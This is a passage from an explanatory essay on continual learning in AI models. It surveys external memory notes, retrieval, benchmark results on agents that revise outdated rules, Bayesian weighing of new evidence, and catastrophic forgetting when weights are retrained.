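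The critics propose a test in which a model is given, in its context window, a long textbook on an entirely new science, unlike anything it has seen, and asked to criticise and extend the theory. They are sure that the model would fail, but they have not shown it. ARC-AGI-3 is a small step towards such a test, and the newest models pass it. But its makers deliberately built the games from ideas that everyone has, such as symmetry and gravity, so the player combines familiar concepts and never needs a new one.

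Most of what a veteran engineer learns in six months at a new foundry is of that familiar kind. She already knows what scrap rates and safety margins are, and has to find out which ones apply there. The critics' argument applies more to the earlier years, when she developed her general judgment. A model that had acquired that judgment in training would not need those years of work, but the design tests suggest that current training supplies it unevenly.

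## Learning from notes stored outside the model

An experienced worker who learns on her first day at a new foundry which alloys crack will still know it the next morning. A model with fixed weights needs an external memory to retain what it learns, and its notes count as on-the-job learning only if it performs better with them than without them.

### From a finished task to the next one

Suppose an agent makes the sealed box larger, and the customer rejects the design because the box no longer fits the slot in the machine. The rejection is feedback, and a human engineer might add a correction that shows how she solved the problem. The software gives the model the transcript and the feedback and asks it to write a lesson, which goes into a database or a folder of text files. When a similar order arrives weeks later, a search finds the lesson and the software adds it to the context window.

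Many systems search by meaning. A separate network turns each note into a list of numbers, an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same for the new task. If q is the list for the task and n the list for a note, the program ranks the notes by

cos(q, n) = q · n / (|q| |n|),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common.

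This ranking works poorly on notes that differ only in small details. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tested it on groups of four documents that were almost identical apart from a date and a measured value. It put the right one first only 20% of the time, which is no better than guessing. A foundry with separate notes on the minimum wall thickness for each of four alloys could have the same problem.

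A growing store also causes what *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls functional forgetting. The old note is still there, but newer ones rank above it and the search stops returning it. The same paper sets four conditions for a note to count as learning: the store preserves it, the agent finds it, the agent uses it, and the result improves. If each condition holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the note helps in 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the cases it was written for.

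### The sealed box as a WHEN–THEN rule

Tablan and colleagues have their agents write each main lesson as one sentence that names a situation and an action. For the sealed box it might be:

When a customer orders a sealed, fanless box and no box of the permitted size can shed the stated heat load, the designer should ask whether that load is a peak and, if it is, design for the average.

This wording keeps both the question that resolved the conflict and a trigger narrow enough to stop the agent from querying every number in a specification. A new session of the model or a human novice could use the rule immediately.

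But the rule leaves out the designer's check that two minutes at 60 watts would hardly warm the box. If the next box and its contents need only a tenth as much heat to warm by the same amount, an agent following the rule would approve it even though the same peak would raise the air inside from 16 to about 23 kelvins above the surroundings, over the limit of 20.

The rule also omits that she became suspicious because the number was round. The same suspicion might be useful for a motor specified at 500 watts, but a search about motors may never return a note about boxes. A broader rule about round numbers would apply to many figures in the specification, and the agent would again have to judge which ones to query, which is a practical case of Ryle's regress.

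Tablan and colleagues try to keep bad rules out of the store. The agent writes rules only after the conversation has ended, so that it doesn't save a confident mistake made halfway through. It may give a reason only if something in the conversation supports it. When it is clear that the agent failed but not what would have worked, the agent may record only what to avoid. It must also copy product names and amounts exactly, and the software can reject a rule that leaves one out. Exact values suit a bank, where the same products come up again. But in the sealed-box rule, they would fix the average load at 35 watts, which is true of one customer.

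### Four attempts at 97 banking tasks

Tablan and colleagues tested the cycle on the invented bank from *τ-Knowledge*. Their agents went through all 97 tasks four times. On every pass, each task's simulated customer had the same goal but could word things differently. The baseline agent could search all the bank's policy documents but kept nothing between attempts. The other agents could also search their own notes, which were empty at the start.

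After each conversation, one version of the agent was told only whether the outcome was right. Another version also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. In two further runs, each model received a finished set of notes that the other model had written from corrections.

| Model | Notes | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 of 97 |
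| Mistral Large | Its own, from verdicts | 10.3% | 16 of 97 |
| Mistral Large | Its own, from corrections | 17.0% | 32 of 97 |
| Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5's | 28.9% | 51 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Its own, from corrections | 39.7% | 62 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large's | 31.4% | 46 of 97 |

For Mistral Large, a model that companies can run on their own computers, verdicts alone raised the success rate to 1.6 times the baseline, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. The gain from corrections was 10.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 5.7 to 15.7. This gain grew with experience, as the model with corrections solved 9 tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth, while the baseline went from 6 to 7. The notes did more than make up for a weak model, because Claude Sonnet 5 gained even more, 14.9 points, from a baseline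 success rate almost four times as high.

Mistral Large failed 84 tasks in all four baseline attempts. It solved 22 of them with corrections and 5 with verdicts. These counts slightly overstate the benefit of the notes, because the model would probably have solved a few of the 84 by luck in a second baseline run. The comparison of overall success rates does not have this problem.

In the fourth round, the corrected agent still failed 74 of the 97 tasks, although it had already either solved each one or received the full solution after failing it. The search may have missed some of the notes, and one sentence about the decisive action gives little guidance for a task with many steps. The model also makes ordinary mistakes, like the earlier agents at this bank. After solving a task, the corrected agent solved it again in the next round 65% of the time, compared with 61% for the baseline and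 88% for the agent that learned from verdicts. It may have been less consistent than the agent that learned from verdicts because it was solving harder tasks.

### Notes written by another model

A company can keep its notes when it replaces a model, but they are useful then only if the new model can work with notes it did not write. In the transfer runs, each model could search the other model's notes but not add to them. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts with Claude Sonnet 5's notes, compared with 17.0% with its own. Part of this difference arises because its own store started empty, and its success rate with its own notes was 23.7% in the final round. Claude Sonnet 5, the stronger model, also improved by 6.6 points with Mistral Large's notes.

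Claude Sonnet 5's notes helped more than Mistral Large's, mainly because more of them covered tasks that the model reading them could not do alone. Claude Sonnet 5 had solved 49 tasks that Mistral Large had never solved alone, while Mistral Large had solved only 7 that Claude Sonnet 5 hadn't. With the other model's notes, each model succeeded in about 31% of its attempts at these tasks, though 7 tasks are too few to give a reliable figure for Claude Sonnet 5.

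Other research has found that notes transfer less reliably between models. Tablan and colleagues cite MemCollab, a 2026 paper which reports that a model can score lower with another model's notes than with none, because the notes record the other model's habits and shortcuts as well as facts about the task. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports that when a weaker model took over from a stronger one, performance fell 4 to 7% less with material prepared by its method than with earlier methods.

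Notes can mislead the model that wrote them too. Claude Sonnet 5 solved one banking task in three of four attempts without notes, in none of four with its own notes, and in all four with Mistral Large's notes. The result may be due to chance, since it comes from a single task, but it would also occur if the model had written a rule for one situation and applied it to another that looked similar.

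### Whether a lesson helps with a new task

The banking experiment is better evidence of retention than of transfer to new cases, because it repeated the same 97 tasks. The researchers sell the memory system they tested and ran each condition only once, though they have released the data and the test software. The feedback came from a program that was never wrong, whereas most customers don't know exactly which action would have been correct, and some are mistaken.

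The first round offers a small test of transfer, because an agent that reached its last tasks already had notes from most of the others. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks in that round against the baseline's 6, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26 against 22. But Tablan and colleagues treat each pair of scores as equal and suggest that each banking task depends on its own rule. This result resembles the failure on the valve body that Murrin's objection predicts.

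More general lessons seem to help with a wider range of tasks. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave agents a series of different tasks on websites, such as finding an order in an online shop. After each task, the model judged whether it had succeeded and wrote down strategies, such as checking an identifier before acting on it, but left out the details of the case. Over nearly 700 tasks, these notes raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, from 46.7% to 53.9%. Two other models gained 8.3 and 4.6 percentage points. On a test of repairing real software, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rose from 54.0% to 57.4%.

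The web tasks were new, but they often used the same websites as earlier tasks, so a lesson about one shop's menus could help with the next order. Tasks that involved several websites are a stricter test. Ouyang and colleagues call the improvement on these tasks notable, but there were only 29 of them, and each of the three models solved one or two more with notes than without.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, found larger gains. Their agent practised on one set of tasks in simulated phone and computer apps, wrote notes, and was then tested on other tasks. The notes raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 57.2%. Nobody gave the agent the right answers during practice, but it could learn from whether its code ran or failed. This is good evidence against the strong form of Murrin's objection, at least where tasks share tools and procedures.

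These two studies also show how accurate the feedback has to be. In *ReasoningBank*, the model judged its own success or failure, and on the shopping tasks it was right 72.7% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different accuracy and found little difference between 70% and 90%. The notes therefore remained useful even when some of the lessons were wrong. Recording lessons from failures also helped. On the shopping tasks, the success rate was 39.0% without notes, 46.5% with lessons from successes only, and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures.

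Zhang and colleagues tested an agent that labelled items in financial reports and updated its notes after each one. Its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when it wasn't told whether its labels were right, but rose to 76.7% when it was given the right answers. On another financial test, which involved calculation, the agent improved even without answers. An agent that designs pump housings would face both kinds of task, and might write dozens of notes about service life before the first fatigue crack appears.

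### What summarising loses

A store that only grows becomes slow and expensive to read, so some systems have the model rewrite all of its notes in a shorter form. Zhang and colleagues report that one earlier system of this kind had 18,282 tokens of notes after 60 steps on the app tasks, and its accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model rewrote the notes in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent scored with no notes.

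Their own system keeps the notes as separate items and never rewrites them all at once. Each item has a count of how often the agent marked it helpful or harmful. The model proposes new items and changes to individual ones, and an ordinary program merges them and removes duplicates. Zhang and colleagues argue that models, unlike people, do better with long and detailed notes because they can pick out what is relevant. Long notes also cost less than one might expect from their length. In one test, the provider had already processed and stored 91.8% of the input, which cut the price of the input by 82.6%.

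Zahn and Chana measured how much a model loses when compaction replaces its context with a summary. They used invented drug measurements, each with a compound, a target and a number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered almost every question correctly with as many as 7,000 of these in its context window. They then had it summarise 2,000 of them, which shrank 111,000 characters to about 3,000. Using the summary, it answered 8 of 20 questions about the original facts correctly and said it did not have the information for the other 12. From this they report that compaction lost 60% of the facts.

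Twenty questions after a single summary are very little evidence for the 60% loss, and that figure is hard to reconcile with the summary's length. If 40% of the facts had survived, 800 facts would have to fit in 3,000 characters, or fewer than four characters each. That is barely enough for a number such as 47.3, without the compound's name. In another of the paper's tests, the same model answered no questions correctly after only fivefold compression. The true loss for facts of this kind is probably much worse than 60%. They are also the hardest kind to summarise, because no measurement can be worked out from the others, whereas an engineer's records are repetitive.

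A second experiment, which the researchers ran five times, is closer to real work. They placed 20 unusual decisions in a long conversation about a software project, such as retrying a failed request seven times instead of the usual three. The share of decisions that survived was 91% after one round of summarising, 62% after two and 46% after three. When a decision was lost, the model went back to the usual choice without reporting a gap. The pump housing's wall could return to the handbook's figure in the same way.

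The second and third rounds correspond to compressing the conversation by factors of 17 and 31. If the same pattern held for an engineer's six months of records, summaries that kept one token in twenty would lose about 40% of her exceptions to the handbook.

Zahn and Chana's remedy is to store each fact separately under a key made from its subject and property. The foundry's thinnest wall would have the key "foundry, minimum wall" and the value "4 mm", and no later summary would change it. In their compaction tests, this method gave the right answer to every question, though it missed 20% when the questions were worded unusually. It suits facts that somebody knows to look up. It works less well for the lesson of the sealed box, because a designer who hasn't thought to ask about peaks won't look for the answer.

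### Memory in current products

Commercial products already include many of these features. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude a folder where it can create, read, edit and delete files, which remain after the session ends. Claude looks in the folder before starting a task and opens files as it needs them. Anthropic lists learning from past feedback as one of the tool's uses.

Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* distinguishes between instructions that a Claude Code user writes in a file and notes that Claude writes after the user corrects it or states a preference. The engineer's remark about her foundry could reach the next session if she realises that the model needs to be told and writes it in the file, or if the model recognises that the remark will matter again and makes a note of it.

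Businesses can also share notes between agents. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, a company can let all its agents read one central store and give each user a separate store that agents can change. A log records which agent and session produced each note, and an administrator can restore an earlier version. Gradient Flow wanted this kind of audit and reversal in place before a business lets a model alter its own weights. Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* describes a product in public beta that organizes its memory by channel, not by person. It can use what it learns in a public channel across the workspace, while notes from a private channel stay there. A team could build up a record of local facts that nobody thinks to tell a newcomer, as long as someone mentions them in the channel.

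The forum post *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that good notes and documentation could replace weight updates for most practical purposes, and that they work only moderately well today because models are poor at writing and using them. To write a useful note, a model has to work out what a new session won't know, which means separating what it has learned on the job from what it knows from its weights. It also has to predict how the next session will react to the note. The post describes one model that keeps bringing up a stored remark about apples in conversations where it isn't relevant.

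It proposes training the skill directly. After finishing a task, the model would write notes, and a fresh copy would use them on the same task, on similar ones and on unrelated ones. The reward would depend on the copy's scores, minus a penalty for long notes. The unrelated tasks are meant to teach the model when to ignore its notes. Nobody has tested the proposal in this form, but it would give a model practice in choosing which parts of a job are worth writing down. For example, a sealed-box note that recorded only one customer's 35 watts would score worse than one that also helped with the next customer's box.

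## Assessing new evidence and discarding outdated rules

An agent that saves lessons from its work can save mistaken ones, and correct lessons can become outdated. The argument's fourth premise is that a released model cannot assess new evidence, discard rules that turn out to be wrong and keep the change. External notes can preserve a change, but the model still has to work out the right change to make. That involves four separate tasks: judging whether a report is reliable, finding which rule it affects, deciding whether to narrow or drop that rule, and updating whatever depended on it.

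### The sealed box on a wall

The designer of the sealed box now sizes such boxes for the average load. Suppose a second customer buys the same box for the same equipment and complains that it overheats.

She first has to decide whether to believe the complaint. A thermometer next to a hot component would give a high reading even if the box were fine. Suppose the customer measured properly and mentions that the box hangs flat on a wall.

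Several of her beliefs could now be at fault. The load might average more than 35 watts, each square metre might pass less heat than she assumed, or the rule about average loads might be wrong. The wall suggests another culprit, the surface area. The back face, 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 square metres, sheds almost no heat into the wall, which leaves 0.21 square metres. At the permitted rise of 20 kelvins, the box sheds

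8 × 0.21 × 20 = 33.6 watts,

slightly less than the 35-watt average. The air inside settles nearly 21 kelvins above the surroundings, and a two-minute peak takes it to about 22.

If she drops the rule and sizes wall-mounted boxes for a constant 60 watts, they will need about 2.4 times the volume. If she instead narrows the rule to "size for the average load, and count only the faces that air can reach", a box about 5% longer in each dimension is enough. Brackets that hold the box away from the wall might make the larger size unnecessary.

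She also has to correct the work she based on the old assumption. Her notes may list this box as good for 43 watts, and another wall-mounted order may already be in production, neither of which appears in the complaint.

### How much one failure should count

Most failures have a less obvious cause, so a designer needs some idea of how far a single one should shake her confidence. Bayes' rule gives the answer if she can estimate three probabilities. Let S mean that the rule is sound and F that a box fails. Then

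P(S | F) = P(F | S) P(S) / [P(F | S) P(S) + P(F | not S) P(not S)].

Suppose she gives the rule a 0.9 chance of being sound. A box fails with a chance of 0.05 if the rule is sound, because other things go wrong too, and 0.4 if it is not. After one failure, the chance that the rule is sound is

0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.045 / 0.085 ≈ 0.53.

A second, independent failure lowers the probability that the rule is sound from 0.53 to 0.12. An agent that deletes the rule after one failure will therefore delete a sound rule slightly more often than not, but after two failures the rule is probably unsound.

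These numbers depend on the quality of the reports. Suppose the customers' thermometers are so poor that a fifth of the good boxes also appear to overheat. The chance of a complaint is then 0.24 if the rule is sound and 0.52 if it is not, and one complaint lowers her confidence in the rule only from 0.9 to 0.81. The second failure is also weaker evidence if it is not independent of the first, for example if both boxes hang in the same unusually hot room.

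Software that learns from users often does so without first assessing the new evidence. Kim and Kim, who study how models adapt to a person's tastes, write that standard methods update indiscriminately on noisy interactions and fail to distinguish a real change in preference from a temporary circumstance. Their method scores each interaction first, then adapts selectively.

### Narrowing a rule instead of dropping it

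If the designer considers only whether her rule is sound or unsound, two failures would persuade her to drop it. But both failures involved boxes on walls, so she should also consider that the rule may fail only on walls.

Suppose she had split the original 0.1 evenly between "fails everywhere" and "fails only on walls", with the second meaning a 0.4 chance of failure on a wall and 0.05 elsewhere. After two wall-mounted failures, each of these hypotheses has a probability of 0.44 and "sound everywhere" has 0.12, so she cannot tell from the failures alone whether to narrow the rule or drop it. If the next five free-standing boxes give no trouble, "fails only on walls" rises to 0.72 and "fails everywhere" falls to 0.07, which favours narrowing the rule. A system that records only its failures would lack this evidence.

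The calculation also helps only a learner whose hypotheses include walls. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* stresses this limit of Bayesian inference. The designer thought of walls because she knew how the box loses heat, and that knowledge let her do the 33.6-watt calculation after a single complaint.

An experiment on programming agents supports narrowing the scope of rules. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* that a lesson learned from one family of code repairs can do harm in another. Their system checks each proposed lesson by running tests, then retrieves it only for tasks in the family it came from. With the lessons held fixed, this restriction raised average performance over 12 rounds from 0.713 to 0.816.

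In a further 27 comparisons with the tasks in random order, the restricted memory beat a shared one by 0.063 and an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055. The shared memory was slightly worse than no updates, even though its contents had been useful on some tasks. The task families in this benchmark recur and the software knows which family each task belongs to, but nobody labels a new order for a housing with the lessons that apply to it.

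### When the world changes

The designer's rule was incomplete from the start, but other rules are correct until the world changes. Such change is called drift, and it makes old evidence less valuable even if no failure has occurred. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that the foundry alters its process enough to change the thinnest wall it can reliably make. If a note gave the right figure five years ago, the probability that it is still right is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A model can allow for the note's age only if the note has a date.

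*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) distinguishes drift over time from a move to a new domain, and finds that methods good at handling one may be poor at handling the other. Methods that adapt through the prompt adjusted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later tasks. Methods that train lessons into the weights accumulated knowledge steadily but had difficulty replacing outdated facts.

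Drift can also leave a model with a mix of old and new facts that were never true together. In *RAG or Learning*, Liu, Cao and Li warn of such inconsistent reasoning about time. They add that researchers rarely test updating methods on real facts in the order the facts changed.

### Forty questions about a changing database

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks where experience should help but some of it later becomes misleading. Its 301 problems cover six domains. The agent repairs 19 bugs in two software projects, maps occupied radio channels from 90 scans, estimates survival from an invented disease in 20 rounds of study data, answers 40 questions about a database, plays 120 hands of poker against opponents with fixed strategies, and makes 12 yearly sales forecasts for a furniture retailer. Two or three experts in each field checked that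 the tasks were realistic and that practice should improve performance.

In the database task, the agent answers questions about an online shop whose data on about 150,000 products is stored in ten tables with cryptic names. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries before answering each question. A correct answer after three queries scores 1 − 3/15 = 0.8, and a wrong answer scores zero. Prices in the electronics section are in cents, while all other prices are in dollars, so an agent that remembers this can answer later questions about prices with fewer queries.

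After question 20, the database changes. The designers renamed one table and removed some of its rows, so an old query that uses the former name will fail and alert the agent. The change to the electronics prices is harder to detect. A new column holds the updated prices, but the old column is still there, so a query that used to be right still runs and returns a plausible number. The agent has to infer from a wrong answer that some of its knowledge is out of date, and then work out which part.

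Asawa and colleagues measure each system's gain by running it twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on every problem. To compare different tasks, they divide the average gain by the room that was left for improvement:

normalised gain = (r̄₁ − r̄₀) / (r_max − r̄₀),

where r̄₁ is the average score with experience, r̄₀ the average without it and r_max the highest possible score. On the database questions, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.551 with experience and 0.205 without. Its normalised gain was 0.346/0.795, or about 44%.

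### Full history against dedicated memory

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window, was also the simplest. It captured 25.4% of its available gain across the six tasks. The table compares ways of keeping experience for the two models tested with several methods. The database column is calculated from the reported total scores.

| Model | How it kept its experience | Gain, all tasks | Gain, database | Cost per run |
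|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% | 25% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, which summarises long histories | 23.9% | 44% | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad that the model rewrites | 18.2% | 11% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% | 24% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which extracts facts and fetches the ten most relevant | 20.2% | 36% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, a list of lessons | 8.6% | 7% | $63 |
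| GPT-5.4 | Notepad that the model rewrites | 7.8% | 19% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history outperforms dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for the notepads and for ACE, the method from *Agentic Context Engineering* that had done well in its inventors' own tests, but less clearly for Mem0, which tied with the full history on GPT-5.4. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, the figures for the same systems differ somewhat, and Mem0 leads on that model by 22.4% to 18.9%. The margins of error are large enough that either could be better. Overall, dedicated memory did no better than keeping the full history.

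The database results complicate this conclusion. In the radio, disease and sales tasks, the underlying facts never change, although the agent's view of them does. In the database task, some facts become false, and Claude Code and Mem0 gained far more than full history did with the same models. This may be because a full history includes every obsolete query, while a summary or a search may leave some out. But the totals also include the 20 questions asked before the facts changed, so the advantage may come from ordinary learning.

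Experience sometimes made results much worse. At poker, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 units when it treated each hand as new, but only 115 with its notepad. The notes may have described a strategy the opponent no longer used, since the opponent changes strategy four times in 120 hands. Gain also needs to be read together with the score. In the disease task, the same system had the largest gain of all 12 systems but the lowest score, because its results without experience were even worse.

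### Holding on too long and changing too fast

Asawa and colleagues often saw systems hold on to early, incorrect beliefs about the database even after feedback that their answers were wrong. In the earlier calculation, this would be like leaving the chance that a rule is sound at 0.9 after several failures.

Other agents made the opposite mistake and gave too much weight to the latest result. One agent, forecasting furniture sales in New York, decided that its last forecast for a king-size bed frame had been too high and predicted flat sales of about 228 a year. After the next round's feedback, it decided that this was too low and predicted 321 sales, rising to 580 within four years. The overall score had barely changed, from 0.945 to 0.936, and each score covered 75 forecasts. The agent also had several years of sales data to learn from.

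An agent in the disease task failed to see that its earlier experience was relevant. The 15th set of data lacked the variables that defined 28 of the 36 patient groups. The agent had seen those variables in previous studies, but it decided that the definitions belonged to some other study and gave all 28 groups the same survival estimates, which scored almost nothing.

To see how common these faults are, the researchers split each system's gain into stability, measured on the first problem after conditions change, and plasticity, measured on all the rest. GPT-5.4 showed almost no stability with either full history or ACE, so it gained mainly by learning again in each new phase. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable but adapted less well. The split is rough. In the database task, stability is measured on questions 1 and 21, and no system can have learned anything before question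 1.

### People, newer models and changes to the weights

The 25.4% cannot yet be compared with human performance. The experts who checked the tasks judged them learnable, but Asawa and colleagues report no human scores, and Snorkel AI says it is still collecting them for some tasks. A person would not reach 100% either, because full marks on the database task would require 40 correct answers without a single query, which is impossible for someone who has never seen the database.

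The figure may also understate what current models can do. The newest model in the paper is Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026. Snorkel AI's leaderboard has no newer models, although the company's site lists Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra on other benchmarks. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which also requires learning from experience, rose enormously after April. The research institute Epoch AI has a card-game benchmark with scores for humans, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Epoch AI also measures how much the models learn from one playthrough to the next, but as of September 2026 it analyses those experiments internally and no longer publishes charts of the results.

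All 12 systems had fixed weights. Asawa and colleagues call this a limitation and hope others will submit methods that train during use. The results therefore concern context windows and external memory, and are not evidence that weight updates would handle the migration better or worse.

*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* describes ImprintBench, a benchmark for methods that look up new information and methods that train it into the model's weights. The benchmark draws this information from news events, changes to open-source programming interfaces, and the changing histories of individual users. Its questions test six abilities, including replacing stale beliefs, combining a new fact with older knowledge, and recognising what the system does not know. Both kinds of method showed common, systematic failures, so changing the weights evidently did not solve the problems with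 notes.

### When old lessons do not apply

Whether memory helps depends heavily on how closely the new work resembles the old. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing task sequences designed so that earlier solutions would be useful in later tasks with "naive" sequences, where the tasks were not guaranteed to be related.

Wizwand's *Code Generation on CodeEval-Pro BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro and HumanEval-Pro (1st Pass)*, a page that collects published scores, lists the programming results. An agent without long-term memory scored 44.8% on both kinds of sequence. When the tasks were connected, three memory systems scored 58.3%, 62.5% and 66.7%. The highest score was for MemProbe, which Shu and colleagues designed. In the naive sequence, another memory system scored 44.5%, about the same as the agent without one.

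Memory can lower the score when the tasks are unconnected. For simulated science experiments, Wizwand's *Agent Task Performance on AgentBoard ScienceWorld Naive Stream* lists 64.4% for the agent without memory, but 59.3% and 58.9% for two of the memory systems that had helped with programming. MemProbe, which filters out unreliable experiences before storing the rest, reached 66.7%. In a second set of scores, apparently from a repeat of the same tasks, one of the two weaker systems leads with 67.8%, so the harm may fade once the tasks become familiar.

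Such harm is not inevitable. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models over 346 rounds of work spread across simulated days, and every form of memory beat having none. However, in 11 of 50 comparisons, extra memory software scored below the simple notes and skills that the agent's own software already provided. Elaborate systems also had trouble beating plain ones in *Continual Learning Bench*.

### Updating what depended on the old belief

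A corrected rule is of limited use if other notes still rely on the old one. The designer's note that the box can handle 43 watts does not mention walls, so a search for wall-mounted boxes may miss it. A search for a 40-watt box will return the note with no warning that the rule behind it has changed.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) tested whether models notice such consequences in conversations with a user. In one example, the user cycles to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The second remark doesn't contradict the first, but it should change the model's advice about commuting. Each of the 400 cases is hidden in up to 150,000 tokens of unrelated conversation. Some involve two remarks about the same fact, such as living in Seattle and then arranging utilities for a flat in Portland. In harder cases, like the cycling example, a change to one fact undermines another.

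Chao and colleagues asked three questions about each case. One was whether the old belief still held. Another assumed that it did, such as a request for a maintenance plan for the user's daily ride. The third was a request for help, such as a commuting plan for the week, where the model had to apply the new fact unprompted. The best system they tested answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Models often found the new information but did not act on it, and they tended to accept an outdated assumption when the user's question contained it.

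Some of these failures may be reasonable caution. In one case, a user who had settled into life in Portland mentions a scorpion in a boot and relentless dry heat, and the model is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives there. A person might suspect the user is on holiday and ask. The model cannot ask the invented users, so the test does not distinguish a model that missed the clue from one that found it too weak.

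*HorizonBench* (Li, 2026) tested models on users whose preferences change. The models failed to update their beliefs whether users expressed the change openly or indirectly, so vague clues are not the only cause. The length of the conversation made no difference either, so a bigger context window is unlikely to fix the problem.

Chao and colleagues propose doing the work earlier, when a new memory is stored. Their prototype looks for older memories that the new one affects and revises them. For the sealed box, this would mean searching for everything that relied on six exposed faces as soon as the designer reports the problem, before the next customer asks for 40 watts.

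A model that repeatedly edits its lessons in this way can also introduce errors. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compares lessons that a model writes from all its experiences at once with lessons that it revises batch by batch. In one test sequence, the researchers know each puzzle's type and correct solution, so if a model receives correct examples of two types and later merges them into one lesson, the mistake must come from the rewriting. The designer would make the same mistake if she combined her notes on wall-mounted and free-standing boxes into a single rule about boxes.

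### When the prompt contradicts what the model knows

In all these cases, the old belief and the new evidence were both in the model's context or its notes. Often the old belief, like the handbook's 3-millimetre wall, is in the weights instead, and only the new evidence is in the prompt.

*Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites research by Geng and colleagues, which found that a growing history in the context window can substantially change both the beliefs a model states and how it behaves afterwards. Many researchers regard this as a defect, because a persistent user could talk a model out of a correct belief. The paper uses this effect by giving a model the hypotheses it has already investigated and the result of each test, so that its expectations about the next hypothesis reflect those results.

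Whether this readiness to accept corrections is a defect or a useful ability depends on the quality of the evidence. In the discovery system, the model receives only hypotheses that a test has confirmed or rejected, but on the job it receives remarks from people who may be right, mistaken or dishonest. It should give up the handbook's figure when the engineer describes her foundry's scrap rate, but keep the bank's policy when a customer invents an exception. The agents at the fictional bank sometimes believed the customer without checking, so accepting corrections readily does not prove that a model can judge them well.

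A company can settle some, but not all, of these conflicts in advance by telling the model that the engineer's measurements overrule the handbook and that customers' claims never overrule bank policy. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* reports that systems combining several kinds of memory still leave open which record should prevail when two disagree. The survey also notes that an external note can be given an expiry date, a source and a previous version, which are much harder to attach to a lesson that training has spread across the model's weights.

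## Why training on new material erases old knowledge

Developers can train a lesson into a model's weights so that it lasts without notes, but the same weights store the rest of the model's knowledge. If training on one foundry's records teaches a model the right wall thickness but makes it worse at heat transfer problems, the foundry may be no better off. A severe loss of this kind is called catastrophic forgetting.

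### How a new task overwrites an old one

An ordinary neural network has no separate place for each subject. A weight that helps it answer questions about iron castings may also help with aluminium castings or French grammar. Each step of training changes the weights θ by the rule

θ ← θ − η ∇L_new(θ),

where L_new is the loss on the new material, ∇L_new is its gradient (the direction in which that loss rises fastest), and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The old material doesn't appear in the rule. A small step changes the loss on the old material by about −η ∇L_old · ∇L_new, so the old loss falls if the two gradients point in similar directions and rises if they point in opposite ones. Nothing corrects a rise, because the program never calculates the old loss.

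Suppose a network has a single weight, w. Its loss on questions about iron is 2(w − 1)², and earlier training has set w to 1, where this loss is zero. Its loss on questions about aluminium is 0.5(w − 3)², which starts at 2. Training on aluminium alone moves w to 3, which reduces the aluminium loss to zero but raises the iron loss to 8.

Much of this damage happens late. At w = 2.6, the network has made 96% of its possible improvement on aluminium and suffered 64% of the eventual damage on iron. The other 36% of the damage occurs during the last 4% of the improvement.

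McCloskey and Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, in networks that were tiny by today's standards. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) point out that it comes from learning tasks one after another. If examples of all the tasks are mixed together, training can optimize the weights for all of them at once.

### The comparison with the brain

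People learn one thing after another without such losses, and Transformer attributes this to a division of labour between the hippocampus and the neocortex. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap little, while the neocortex adjusts its connections gradually, more like an artificial network. An external memory resembles the hippocampus in one way, since adding a note leaves the other notes intact.

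Kirkpatrick and colleagues rely on a different finding, about the neocortex. When a mouse learns a skill, some connections between its neurons strengthen, and the tiny spines at these connections grow. The spines stay enlarged while the mouse learns other tasks, and if experimenters erase them, the mouse loses the skill. The brain therefore seems to protect the connections that a skill depends on.

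These comparisons have given researchers ideas, but they are weak evidence that a method will work in a language model. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) finds several open questions about the best-known method based on protected connections, including its theoretical basis and how widely it applies. People also forget. Transformer's writer passed calculus 12 years ago and expects she would now fail a quiz on it. But she forgot gradually, while a network can lose an ability within a thousand training steps.

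### Protecting the weights that matter most

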